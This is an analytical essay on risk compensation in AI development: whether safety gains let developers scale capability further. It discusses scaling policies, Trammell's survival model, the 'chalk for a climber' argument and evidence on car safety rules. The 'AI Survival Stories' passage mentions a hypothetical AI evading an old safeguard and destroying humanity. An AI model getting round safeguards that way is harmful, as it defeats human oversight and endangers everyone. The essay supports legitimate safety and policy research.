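# Risk compensation when demonstrated safety earns an AI developer permission to scale further

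## How showing safety can earn permission to scale

Risk compensation means taking more risk because something has become safer. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, trading some of the added safety for a faster trip. Economists also call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled nearly all the benefit of mandatory car safety equipment by driving more dangerously. The extra risk can offset some or all of a safety improvement, or even exceed it and leave people worse off than before.

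The same thing could happen with artificial intelligence. AI companies generally want to build stronger models, and since 2023 a number of them have published policies that allow more powerful models once safeguards improve. Progress on safety therefore also brings a company closer to building something more dangerous. Such a policy may be meant to work this way, but it may also mean that years of safety research leave the total risk about where it was.

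### Capability, safeguards and hazard

Capability is what an AI system can do, such as write software, run a long project without supervision, or talk a novice through a laboratory protocol. Scaling means increasing it. METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, applies the word in its proposal *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) to any push of capabilities "beyond what's been seen before". This includes better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as well as bigger training runs. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, used a similar definition in the first version of its own policy and named two routes, more computing power in training and better algorithms. It makes sense to count wider deployment as scaling too, because the same model carries a very different level of risk with a hundred million users than with ten testers.

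Safeguards are measures meant to keep a capability from causing harm. METR gives the example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer would need to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get that help, whether by monitoring use, restricting it or training the model to refuse with very high reliability. The developer would also need to prevent theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief could remove the other protections. A safety gain is a reduction in the risk from a given level of capability, due to better safeguards or better safety knowledge. Releasing a weaker model also lowers risk, but it isn't a safety gain because it lowers the level of capability.

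Hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of dangerous technology, uses the same idea, adding up the hazard over time to get the probability of survival. If the monthly hazard is a constant h, the chance of getting through n months is (1 − h)^n. At 1% a month, that is 89% for one year and about 55% for five. These figures also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mean human extinction or something equally complete and permanent, while the threshold in Anthropic's 2023 policy was thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

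Engineers and economists use "hazard" differently. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that in safety engineering a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a toxic chemical in a plant, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The economists' meaning is the useful one here because the argument is about rates.

Some risk builds up over time, and some comes with each advance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named these state risk and step risk in *Superintelligence*; Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk". The standard example of a state risk, used in the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, is an asteroid strike, which becomes likelier the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids. For an AI developer, a state risk might be the theft of model weights, which thieves can attempt as long as the weights exist. A step risk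 might be that the first training run at a new level produces a model its makers fail to control.

Speed affects total risk differently for state risk and step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if all the risk is state risk, moving faster through the dangerous levels lowers the total, provided that a safer level lies beyond them. Stopping permanently at a level with some hazard makes a catastrophe certain eventually. With step risk, if each new technology is an experiment with its own fixed chance of disaster, running the experiments sooner changes only when the risk is taken, and avoiding the risk means skipping some of them. A developer that turns a safety gain into capability can take on both kinds of risk, step risk when it moves to the higher level and state risk for every month it stays there.

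Much of the current discussion of how developers can show that their safeguards are good enough centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Feakins and colleagues trace the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965; aerospace and car makers use it too. Engineers remove the hazards they can and reduce the likelihood or severity of the others. A designated risk owner must then either accept the residual risk or spend more to reduce it. Under British regulation, risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner can stop once the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A developer can therefore make a sound safety case while real risk remains, because it has to show only that the remaining risk is tolerable.

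Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Safety cases for AI tend to be written just before release and to rest on tests that found nothing wrong. The safety case for an aircraft engine also draws on design decisions made over years, because passing tests is not enough to show that an engine is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a further difficulty. Aviation and nuclear engineers work with stable designs that fail in known ways, whereas an AI model's risks change with fine-tuning, the software around it and the setting in which people use it. A safety case written for a model may therefore not cover the same model once it has new tools.

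### Three ways to limit a developer

"Show that it is safe and you may go on" could describe any of three arrangements, and people often run them together.

Companies have adopted one way of tying scaling to safety, the conditional scaling commitment, which is a promise to train or release models above a set capability only once specified safeguards are in place. Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and pledged to pause scaling whenever it outpaced the company's ability to meet the next level's safety requirements. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, the company dropped the pause pledge in February 2026, by which time 11 other companies had similar frameworks. Every policy that METR examined in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) set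 capability thresholds, for example on a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, points out that frontier safety policies use capability as a proxy for risk. They list capabilities and the safeguards each one requires, and a company can comply without estimating the hazard its models pose. Whether that hazard rises or falls when the company gets permission to move to the next capability level therefore depends on how quickly the required safeguards tighten as capability increases.

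A risk ceiling sets a fixed limit directly on the assessed hazard that a developer may cause. Any developer may scale until it reaches that limit, with whatever mix of capability and safeguards it likes. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, sees value in writing down what level of risk is unacceptable, since this forces people to decide how much they will accept. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, from a think tank on AI policy, tentatively suggests that companies choose the risk threshold for Anthropic's fourth safety level from a range that tops out at 0.01% a year, and set the threshold for the third level a hundred times lower. But those thresholds apply to risk before any safeguards, so they serve to classify models, and a developer cannot earn room to scale by improving its safeguards. A ceiling that a developer can scale up to has to count the risk that remains after safeguards.

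GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* says a model's absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and offer little evidence. This is a problem for a risk ceiling, which in practice limits someone's estimate of the risk.

Under an earned allowance, a developer with a better safety showing gets a higher limit on the risk it may cause, and one with a poor showing gets a lower limit. This gives developers an incentive to be safe, because room to scale is probably the reward that AI companies want most. But it is an odd reward for safety, because it is permission to be less safe. Other schemes favour safer firms without doing this. A proposal in Lawfare, for example, would make the whole industry pay when one firm causes a catastrophe that it cannot afford to compensate. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, much as American banks pay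 for deposit insurance. The formula might include computing power and AI revenue, in which case a firm that scaled up would owe a larger share. Good behaviour would reduce its bill without raising the amount of risk it may cause.

### The worry in numbers

Suppose that hazard, in percent per month, equals capability divided by safety. A developer with capability 1 and safety 1 causes a hazard of 1%. If it doubles its safety to 2, the new hazard depends on how much it then increases its capability.

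| Capability after the gain | Safety | Hazard per month | Chance of catastrophe within a year | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 2 | 0.5% | 5.8% | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1% | 11.4% | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5% | 16.6% | 2 |

The offset is the share of the safety gain that the developer loses to added capability or wider use. In this example the gain was worth half a percentage point, the drop from 1% to 0.5% with capability held still. Going to capability 2 gives back the whole half point, for an offset of 1. Going to capability 3 gives back a full point, twice what the safety work had won, and the offset is 2. A developer that stopped at capability 1.5 would cause a hazard of 0.75% and have an offset of one half. In general:

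offset = (final hazard − hazard at unchanged capability) ÷ (original hazard − hazard at unchanged capability)

Any offset below 1 means that the safety work reduced risk, and any offset above 1 means that risk rose.

The three arrangements give different results on the same numbers. A hazard ceiling of 1% lets the developer go to capability 2 but no further. An earned allowance that rises to 1.5% for a developer with safety 2 lets it go to capability 3. Under a conditional scaling commitment, the result depends on the safety level required for capability 2. If the policy requires safety 2, the hazard returns to 1%, and if it requires safety 4, the hazard stays at 0.5%.

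None of these figures is a forecast. A hazard of 1% a month is over 11% a year, more than a thousand times the top of the range IAPS suggested. Dividing capability by safety also assumes that a safety gain cuts risk by the same proportion at every level of capability, and some safeguards surely work better on weak models than on strong ones. The table covers only state risk, so it leaves out any step risk from moving to capability 3. It also leaves out the time scaling takes, which would lower the risk in the first year. If the developer needed six months to reach capability 2, and its hazard stayed at 0.5% a month until then, the chance of a catastrophe in that year would be 8.6% rather than 11.4%, even though the offset would eventually be complete.

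*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives one reason to take seriously the possibility that a developer would go that far. Deploying a very powerful system could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole, and selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles. Spreading safety techniques therefore may not always reduce existential risk.

The opposing view is that safety rules exist to permit more activity once it is safe enough. Anthropic described the aim of its 2023 policy in these terms, as enabling the safe use of powerful models rather than prohibiting them. On this view, the developer at capability 2 has doubled what its models can do without adding danger, so anyone who found a 1% hazard tolerable before has no new reason to object.

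### Crowding out and false confidence

Safety work can fail to lower risk for other reasons, and two of them are easy to mistake for risk compensation.

Risk compensation differs from crowding out, in which safety work done outside a company replaces work the company would have done itself. Suppose the developer in the example produces its safety of 1 through its own work, and university researchers then publish methods worth another 1. If the developer keeps up its own work, total safety is 2. If it instead moves its safety staff to other projects and relies on the published methods, total safety stays at 1 and, with capability unchanged, the hazard stays at 1%. In risk compensation, total safety does rise to 2, but the developer uses the gain to increase capability. Both effects can result in the same hazard, but a cap on capability does not prevent crowding out, and requiring a company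 to maintain its own safety effort does not stop it from scaling.

The other is false confidence, where the safeguards look better than they are. A developer that believes its safety has doubled, when nothing has changed, may go to capability 2 thinking it is keeping its hazard at 1%. The actual hazard is 2%. There was no safety gain to offset, and better testing would have prevented the mistake. Risk compensation can happen without any mistake, because a developer can measure its safety perfectly, understand exactly what it is trading away, and still choose capability 3.

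Real cases can mix risk compensation with false confidence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its behaviour. It makes models more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing stronger models than they otherwise would have. That would be risk compensation. If the method also made models seem better behaved than they were, some of the added risk came from false confidence. Separating the two would require estimating how safe the models really were and what the companies would have released without the method.

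## How a single developer trades safety gains for capability

In the earlier example, a developer doubled its safety and then moved to capability 2 or capability 3, but the example didn't explain why it would choose one over the other. The choice depends on what the developer wants and how much danger it will accept to get it. In 2024, the economist Philip Trammell, who also co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, published a model of this choice with one developer, no regulator and no rivals. Even in that simple setting, a developer that understands the risks perfectly may respond to safety work by making a catastrophe more likely.

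### The developer's choice

In Trammell's model an AI system either causes an existential catastrophe as soon as the developer deploys it or turns out to be safe. C stands for capability, which covers both how powerful the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. S stands for the amount of safety work. The probability of survival is

survival = exp(−C/S)

where exp(−x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. At C = 0 survival is certain. It falls as capability rises, and falls more slowly when there is more safety work. The ratio C/S is the same one that set the monthly hazard in the earlier example, but here all the risk comes in a single step, at deployment.

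If everyone survives, the developer gets a payoff of C + k. Trammell measures capability, C, by its value to the developer, so a system with C = 2 is worth twice as much as one with C = 1, though it may be only slightly more powerful technically, or vastly more. The constant k is the value of life without the system, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as 0. Most people would presumably rather go without advanced AI than die, so their k is positive.

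The order of events matters a lot. If the developer fixed its capability, C, before other people added safety work, survival would go up. Trammell instead assumes that the developer chooses C after others have done the safety work. Real life is somewhere in between, because people respond to each other's work after a delay. Trammell also assumes that the developer does no safety work of its own, so other people's safety work can't crowd it out.

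The developer wants the highest expected payoff, which is the chance of survival times the payoff if it survives:

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

To find the best C, take the derivative with respect to C and set it to zero:

exp(−C/S) − (1/S) × exp(−C/S) × (C + k) = 0

Dividing by exp(−C/S) leaves 1 = (C + k)/S, so

C = S − k

and, putting that back into the survival formula,

survival = exp(−(1 − k/S))

If S is less than k, the formula gives a negative capability, and the developer builds nothing.

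Comparing proportional changes gives the same result. A small increase in capability raises the payoff by a proportion of 1/(C + k) per unit and lowers survival by a proportion of 1/S per unit. The developer keeps adding capability until the two proportions are equal. If S doubles, C + k must also double, and the effect on survival depends on the sign of k.

When k is zero, doubling C + k doubles C, so the ratio C/S doesn't change and the offset is exactly 1. Survival is exp(−1), or about 37%, however much safety work anyone does.

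When k is positive, doubling S more than doubles C, because k is fixed. With k = 1, raising S from 2 to 4 raises C from 1 to 3. The chance of survival falls from 61% to 47%, whereas it would have risen to 78% if the developer had kept C at 1. Measured by the chance of catastrophe, the offset is about 1.8.

Safety work raises survival only when k is negative, meaning that the developer thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe. Such developers are the most reckless, but they trade away less than the whole safety gain for capability. At k = −1, survival rises from 14% at S = 1 to 33% at S = 10.

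### When more capability stops being useful

So far, we have assumed that more capability always gives the developer more value. Trammell thinks this is unrealistic because systems cost money to build and run, and at some point the extra cost exceeds the extra benefit even if safety is no concern. Suppose extra capability stops being worth its cost at C = 3. For k = 1, the developer's choices are then as follows.

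| Safety work S | Capability, no limit | Survival | Capability, limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

At S = 1, the system is so dangerous that the developer doesn't build it, and everyone survives. The first safety gains lead the developer to build, and survival falls. Without a limit, it keeps falling toward 37%. With a limit of 3, the developer has all the capability it wants once S reaches 4, and further safety gains only raise survival. Survival therefore follows a U shape, with its lowest point at S = 4.

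The offset therefore depends on the range of S being measured. It is 1.8 between S = 2 and S = 4, zero between S = 4 and S = 10, and a little over one half across the whole range from 2 to 10. Someone who measured only the two endpoints would conclude that safety work had been moderately useful and would miss the danger in between.

Trammell uses aviation to explain the shape of this tradeoff. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Making aeroplanes safer therefore led to more crashes by making mass aviation possible. Once flying was common, though, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash on any given flight. An airline that stopped caring about safety altogether could offer only slightly cheaper tickets and save a few minutes on the safety video. Because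 passengers would gain so little by trading away extra safety, they keep most of it.

Trammell illustrates the falling side with a thought experiment about heroin. People apparently enjoy heroin more than alcohol but use it far less, presumably because it is so dangerous, and it kills fewer people. If chemists made it exactly as safe as alcohol, he thinks it would probably become more popular than alcohol is now and kill more people than alcohol does. Activities like this are on the falling side because they offer a large benefit that people currently forgo out of fear. Racing drivers may be in a similar position, since going slightly faster can win a race.

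The sharp corner at S = 4 comes from the model's simplicity. Trammell doubts that a developer would go from trading all of a safety gain for capability to trading none of it. Making planes 1% safer wouldn't make people fly 1% more, but he expects it would make them fly a little more. A realistic curve would have a rounded bottom, and the developer would still trade away some of the safety gain where the curve rises.

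### Who gains when survival falls

In the model, the developer is better off at every step, even as its chance of survival falls. With k = 1 and no limit, its expected payoff rises from 1 at S = 1 to 1.2 at S = 2, 1.9 at S = 4 and 4.1 at S = 10. The developer judges the risk correctly and accepts it in exchange for the capability it wants.

Other people bear the same risk and may judge it differently. Suppose a member of the public gets the same benefit from capability but values life without AI at 10 instead of 1. This person's expected payoff is 10 when the developer builds nothing, then falls to 6.7 at S = 2 and 6.1 at S = 4. It recovers only to 7.7 at S = 10, even though the same safety work has made the developer four times better off.

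A commenter on Trammell's model doubted that a company's leaders differ noticeably from outside safety researchers in how they would trade capability against safety. The commenter argued that many safety researchers also expect enormous benefits from AI, and that even someone who cares mainly about the distant future should accept some risk from AI if it helps with other existential risks. On this view, the two groups disagree mostly about how large the risk is. Trammell agreed that this disagreement could well matter more, but he thought their values differed too. If two people had similar hopes for technology, but one focused on the next few decades and the other on the whole future, he expected he could guess better than chance which of them worked on capabilities.

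How much weight the future gets can change the answer completely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate. If future generations count fully, a human future that never ends has infinite value, and no finite gain can make up for losing it. If the planner discounts the future, faster growth now may be worth having even when extinction eventually follows. A developer who discounts heavily would tend to have a lower k than a planner who doesn't. If everyone shared the developer's k and its beliefs about the risk, they would all accept the lower chance of survival in exchange for the gains, and it would be much harder to call the safety work a failure.

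### Safety work as a cut in the price of capability

Trammell explains this by analogy to shopping. Suppose someone divides her money between carrots and potatoes, and farmers find a cheaper way to grow carrots. She will probably buy more carrots. She may also buy more potatoes with the money she saves, or fewer because carrots now fill her up for less. Carrots stand for capability, potatoes for survival, and the improvement in carrot farming for safety work. With twice as much safety work, the developer can have twice the capability at the same chance of survival, so it gives up half as much survival for each unit of capability as before.

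A developer with a positive k can do without capability. It takes none when the risk per unit of capability is high, so its demand jumps when that risk falls. At k = 0, a world without the system is worth nothing to the developer, so it always takes some capability, in an amount inversely proportional to the risk per unit. A developer with a negative k is desperate enough to take a lot of capability whatever the risk per unit, so lowering that risk changes its behaviour less.

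For safety work to act as a pure price cut, the survival function has to meet a condition. For any two levels of safety S and S′, there must be a single number m such that

survival(C, S) = survival(m × C, S′) for every C

The extra safety lets the developer multiply its capability by m without changing the risk, and m is the same whether the developer starts with a weak system or a strong one. With exp(−C/S), m is S′/S.

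Meeting this condition doesn't determine how far the developer goes. Trammell offers S/(C + S) as another survival function that meets it and says that his results carry over, but the developer behaves quite differently under it. Its expected payoff is S(C + k)/(C + S), which keeps rising with C whenever S is greater than k, so the developer never wants to stop. With k = 1 and a limit of 3 on C, it builds nothing until S passes 1, then goes straight to 3, and survival falls from 1 to about 0.25. C can't rise any further after that, so survival climbs as S grows, reaching 0.77 at S = 10. Survival still follows a U shape, but nearly all the damage happens at once. Nobody knows which function describes AI, so I would put little weight on the exact survival figures from either.

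A commenter also pointed out that some uses of AI surely carry no existential risk, whereas the original function, exp(−C/S), starts falling with the first bit of capability. Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still perfectly safe. Survival needn't drop sharply from there either. If survival is 1 − C²/S, the first small step beyond that system barely lowers it, yet a developer with k = 0 chooses C = √(S/3), so survival is two-thirds at every level of S.

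Almost any survival function also gives reason to expect that safety work will, to some extent, lower the added risk of greater capability. A system with no dangerous capability has no risk to remove, so the benefit of safety work starts at zero and can only grow as capability rises. At least over some range, then, safety work helps a stronger system more than a weaker one, which makes the stronger one more attractive.

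### Which safety gains a developer keeps

The same argument also shows which safety work should do the most good. Trammell recommends work that greatly reduces the risk of deploying the medium-capability system the developer already planned to release, but not the risk of deploying a stronger one it is holding back out of fear. The developer then has to give up less to survive, while extra capability remains as risky as before.

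The developer with k = 1 and S = 2 chooses capability 1 and has a 61% chance of survival. Suppose that researchers find a safeguard that doubles safety, but only for systems up to capability 1. The developer would stay at capability 1, because a stronger system would lose the protection and capability 1 was already the best choice without it. Survival would rise to 78%, with none of the gain offset by higher capability. A safeguard that doubled safety at every level would lead the developer to choose capability 3, which would lower survival to 47%.

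Unfortunately, the developer prefers the second, general safeguard, which gives it an expected payoff of about 1.9, compared with 1.6 for the limited one. A company that chooses safety research by its usefulness to the company will therefore lean toward research whose benefits it can trade for capability. This can happen without cynicism, because it is sensible for a safety team to ask whether a method will still work on the next model.

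Working on the safety of the most capable systems is also sometimes the right choice, and Trammell notes many other reasons to do it. An outsider who helps protect a model due out next month may just crowd out the work of the company's own staff, while research on much later systems runs less of that risk. And if the developer is going to build the stronger system regardless, a safeguard that stops working at capability 1 offers little protection.

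A long lag between the safety gain and the developer's chance to exploit it also reduces risk while it lasts. In the earlier example, a six-month delay lowered the first year's risk even though the developer eventually traded the whole gain for capability. With a two-year delay, the chance of a catastrophe over that period would be 11% instead of 21%.

Lags also make compensation hard to notice. A researcher who publishes a safety method and sees no faster release a month later has learned very little about the method's long-run effect. Trammell thinks safety work usually does lower risk in practice, partly because of this delay and partly because many activities are already done nearly as much as is useful. A developer that underestimates how well its safeguards work will also trade away less of the safety gain for capability, although mistaken beliefs can just as easily make the problem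 worse.

### Whether anyone is holding back

Risk compensation on a significant scale requires a developer that would go much further if it weren't worried about safety. The main objection to applying Trammell's model to AI is that no such developer exists. One commenter called this kind of caution "meaningful restraint" and didn't see it at the time. AI companies were already going about as fast as money, chips and talent allowed, and might continue that way until they succeeded or met disaster. A developer like this is on the rising side of the U. A safety gain wouldn't make it go any further, so safety work is straightforwardly good.

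Trammell largely agreed. He wrote that there wasn't much restraint in AI, so his condition mostly wasn't met, and that he didn't know whether compensation was a big problem in the field. But he expected this to change. The AI systems of 2024 were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so fear of them caused little restraint. If developers later have systems that could bring something like utopia but also carry a serious chance of catastrophe, they will forgo an enormous benefit by waiting, and compensation should be strong.

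Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. If security and alignment had been better by November, Anthropic would presumably have started then. This is the trade in Trammell's model, where a safety gain would let the developer start earlier. The delay shows some restraint, but six weeks is short, and Anthropic still plans to train the model. This looks like a developer slightly below its limit, and Trammell's model predicts much less compensation from such a developer than from one that is holding back a great deal.

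Some safety researchers use a different test. If safety gains let companies move faster, then stopping all work on building safe AI should slow them down, and these researchers think it barely would. I find this fairly persuasive about the industry as a whole, but less so about the most cautious companies, which matter more than their number suggests. If the most reckless developer can do as it likes, safety research may not help much anyway. Risk compensation matters most where governments or the companies themselves have restrained everyone, because there a promising but inadequate safety method could persuade careful people to go ahead.

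The commenter who raised the restraint objection argued that technical safety work can help even when every developer is holding back. The danger then comes from whichever developer sees the least risk, since that one will press ahead first. A lot of technical safety work helps people form a shared view of how large the risks are and how much each safeguard reduces them, which makes such an outlier less likely. Trammell replied that if much safety work has this effect, the worry about compensation is a reason to make sure it continues to do so.

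### Failing later, from higher up

Another argument that safety work can backfire avoids the restraint objection because it doesn't require anyone to be holding back. The philosophy paper *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) begins with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The kind thing to do is refuse, because with the chalk she would climb higher and die when she fell, instead of breaking a few bones now.

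Their argument about AI has the same structure. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and assume that a failure will happen sooner or later (Certain Failure). The more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we should expect things to go (Getting Worse). Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure (Comparison). If we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse, then we shouldn't provide the safety measures.

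In Trammell's model, the developer responds to safety by choosing more capability. Cappelen and his co-authors instead compare the developer to a climber who would keep climbing anyway, and whose chalk only delays her fall. They have in mind a developer going at full speed, the kind whose safety gains are secure according to Trammell. Their argument is therefore not strictly about risk compensation, although the outcome may look the same.

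Suppose that a failure this year would kill 10,000 people and a failure three years from now would kill a million. If a failure is certain, and people abandon the technology after the first one, then a safeguard that prevents this year's failure leads to 990,000 more deaths. To be worth having, the safeguard would need to bring the chance of the later failure below 1%. This explains the paper's skeptical assessment of safety measures that only make disasters rarer, since rarer disasters come later, when AI is stronger.

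I would doubt the Certain Failure premise first. Cappelen and colleagues defend it by arguing that safety can't improve fast enough. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a physical off-switch, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety also requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage at random. AI might help with the safety work, but even if its powers to protect and to harm grew at the same rate, its power to harm would sometimes be greater, and one such period could be enough for safety to fail.

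These are good reasons to think that failure is likely, but they don't show that it is certain. Failure is certain in the end if its yearly chance never falls below some fixed level above zero. But if that chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 2%. The premise therefore depends on the risk having a floor, and the examples make a floor plausible but don't show how high it is. If the floor were one in a million a year, failure would be certain only over a period so long that it is hard to see why it should affect decisions about safeguards today.

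The recent evidence doesn't settle the matter. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an assessment openly based on intuition, says that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This counts against the view that safety is already improving faster than danger is growing, but it doesn't show that safety can never do so. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne developed the case for pessimism, and Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replied that they had not substantiated their claim that extremely powerful AI would end up in destructive conflict with humanity. Even if Svarc is right, misuse or an ordinary accident could kill 10,000 people.

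Getting Worse acknowledges two exceptions to its argument. The first is protection that works during a fall, such as a net under the climber or handles fixed to the rock. The handles help her climb higher, but she can also grab them on the way down, so the paper accepts that they might be a great idea. For AI, this favours measures that limit the damage from a failure over measures that only prevent one. The second exception is a maximum level of damage. Once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, extra height makes no difference, and every further minute on the rock is a minute of life. Similarly, if AI reached the point where any failure would kill everyone, delaying failure would become valuable again. Getting Worse accepts that such a maximum would limit its argument, but leaves open whether AI has one, since some outcomes could be worse than extinction.

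*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* compares safety measures to chalk that helps a climber get higher before falling. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper complained that it overlooks pausing, which the commenter considers the central safety measure. The comparison doesn't fit a pause, or any safeguard that comes with a firm limit on capability, because these delay failure without making AI more powerful in the meantime. So at most the argument counts against safety work that lets capability keep growing.

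The paper also mostly leaves out the benefits of AI. It acknowledges in a footnote that maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aeroplanes and therefore to deadlier crashes, but it agrees that mass air travel is worth it. It considers the same defence of AI too speculative when everyone could die. A developer in Trammell's model would disagree, at least up to C = S − k.

### Whether an early accident would help

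Much of the severity argument depends on an early failure stopping AI developers, as a broken leg stops the climber. If they carry on after a failure that kills 10,000 people, the failure that kills a million comes anyway, and a safeguard that prevents the smaller failure simply saves 10,000 lives.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a version of this objection. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack a bigger one, but of course you should still save it. They reply that real cases are less certain, since the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. They add that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which will bring the final disaster closer. This is also risk compensation, because investors respond to apparent safety by funding riskier development.

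*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes a "Crucial Scenario" in which a safety technology stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and companies keep building stronger systems. In 2040 one of these gets past the old safeguard and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned further development in time. Preventing accidents can therefore make a ban less likely. They suggest that safety advocates put more effort into ensuring that accidents and near-accidents have political effects, and that this may be a reason to prefer holding companies liable after accidents to licensing their products in advance.

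They don't conclude that anyone should let a city burn. Preventing a given accident certainly spares the victims, and it may hardly change the chance of a ban. To lead to a ban, an accident would have to be large enough to alarm people, clearly caused by an AI system, and hard to blame on a flaw that engineers could fix. The airship industry never recovered from the Hindenburg, and nuclear accidents made reactors much harder to build. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and neither has led to a ban. An AI failure could easily lead to a public inquiry, a patch and a new release a few months later instead of a ban.

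## What happened in other fields when activities became safer

In Trammell's model, the offset depends on how much the developer is holding back and what it thinks it has to lose. Nobody has measured either for an AI company. But economists have tried for about fifty years to measure the offset for drivers, and airline and bank regulators have for decades granted something close to earned allowances. The results vary widely, and the reasons they vary matter more for AI than any single figure.

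### Car safety rules in the United States

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made carmakers fit new safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for every occupant, an energy-absorbing steering column, a windshield that resists penetration, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without this equipment. In his 1975 paper Peltzman compared the actual national road death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the rules, and found no sign that the rules had saved lives.

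Peltzman's explanation was that drivers want to arrive quickly as well as safely. According to a hostile review, *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977), his theory is that drivers weigh the time they save by driving aggressively, and the money they could earn in that time, against the expected loss from a crash. Protective equipment reduces that loss, so they drive more aggressively and crash more often.

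If 120 people would have died in cars in a year without the equipment, the engineers expected the equipment to cut that to 100. Peltzman estimated that deaths stayed near 120, an offset of about 1, with fewer people dying inside cars and more pedestrians dying. Non-fatal accidents also increased. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a monograph Peltzman published the same year, claims only that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

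Other researchers soon challenged Peltzman's statistics. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, a published exchange between the two men (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), Joksch rebuilt Peltzman's equations and found them too unstable to predict how many people would have died without the rules, a prediction on which the whole result depended. He also thought that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones, and he built a mock model of pedestrian deaths to show how easy the method was to misuse. Robertson objected that the death rates combined cars and motorcycles, although the rules covered only cars. After he corrected for this and removed some doubtful proxy measures, regulation appeared to have saved lives. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.

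Peltzman no longer defends the estimate. In an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the paper "a primitive piece of work" and says he would tell an undergraduate who handed it in to do it again. He maintains that his critics accept the basic theory of an offsetting response and dispute only its size in particular cases. That slightly overstates the agreement, since Robertson also rejected the theory of driver behaviour, but it fairly describes the view most economists came to hold.

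The 1975 evidence comes from one country and one big change in the rules, so anything else that altered the death rate in the same years, such as more young drivers or more motorcycles, could be mistaken for a behavioural response. The estimate changed a lot when researchers controlled for different factors, and the data are consistent with any offset from near zero to 1. The paper's lasting contribution was a way to test the idea by looking at people whom the safety measure doesn't protect.

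### Seat belt laws

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, had much better data for that test. In December 1984, New York passed the first American law requiring drivers to wear seat belts, and every other state except New Hampshire followed at different times over about the next eleven years. Some states let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement), while others let them fine only drivers they had stopped for another reason (secondary enforcement). Cohen and Einav could therefore compare states with and without a law in the same year. They also had roadside counts of belt use from 1983 to 1997.

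A driver's seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if belts make drivers careless, more of these people should die as more drivers buckle up.

When Cohen and Einav looked only at changes in seat belt use caused by belt laws, they found that more belt use reduced deaths inside cars and did not significantly change deaths outside them. The dates of these laws depended mostly on politics and the legislative calendar, and had little to do with recent deaths. A simpler comparison had linked more belt use to more deaths both inside and outside cars, partly because people are more likely to wear belts where driving is dangerous. The relationship reversed when they compared each state with itself over time, and the fall in deaths inside cars was larger when they used only the changes caused by the laws.

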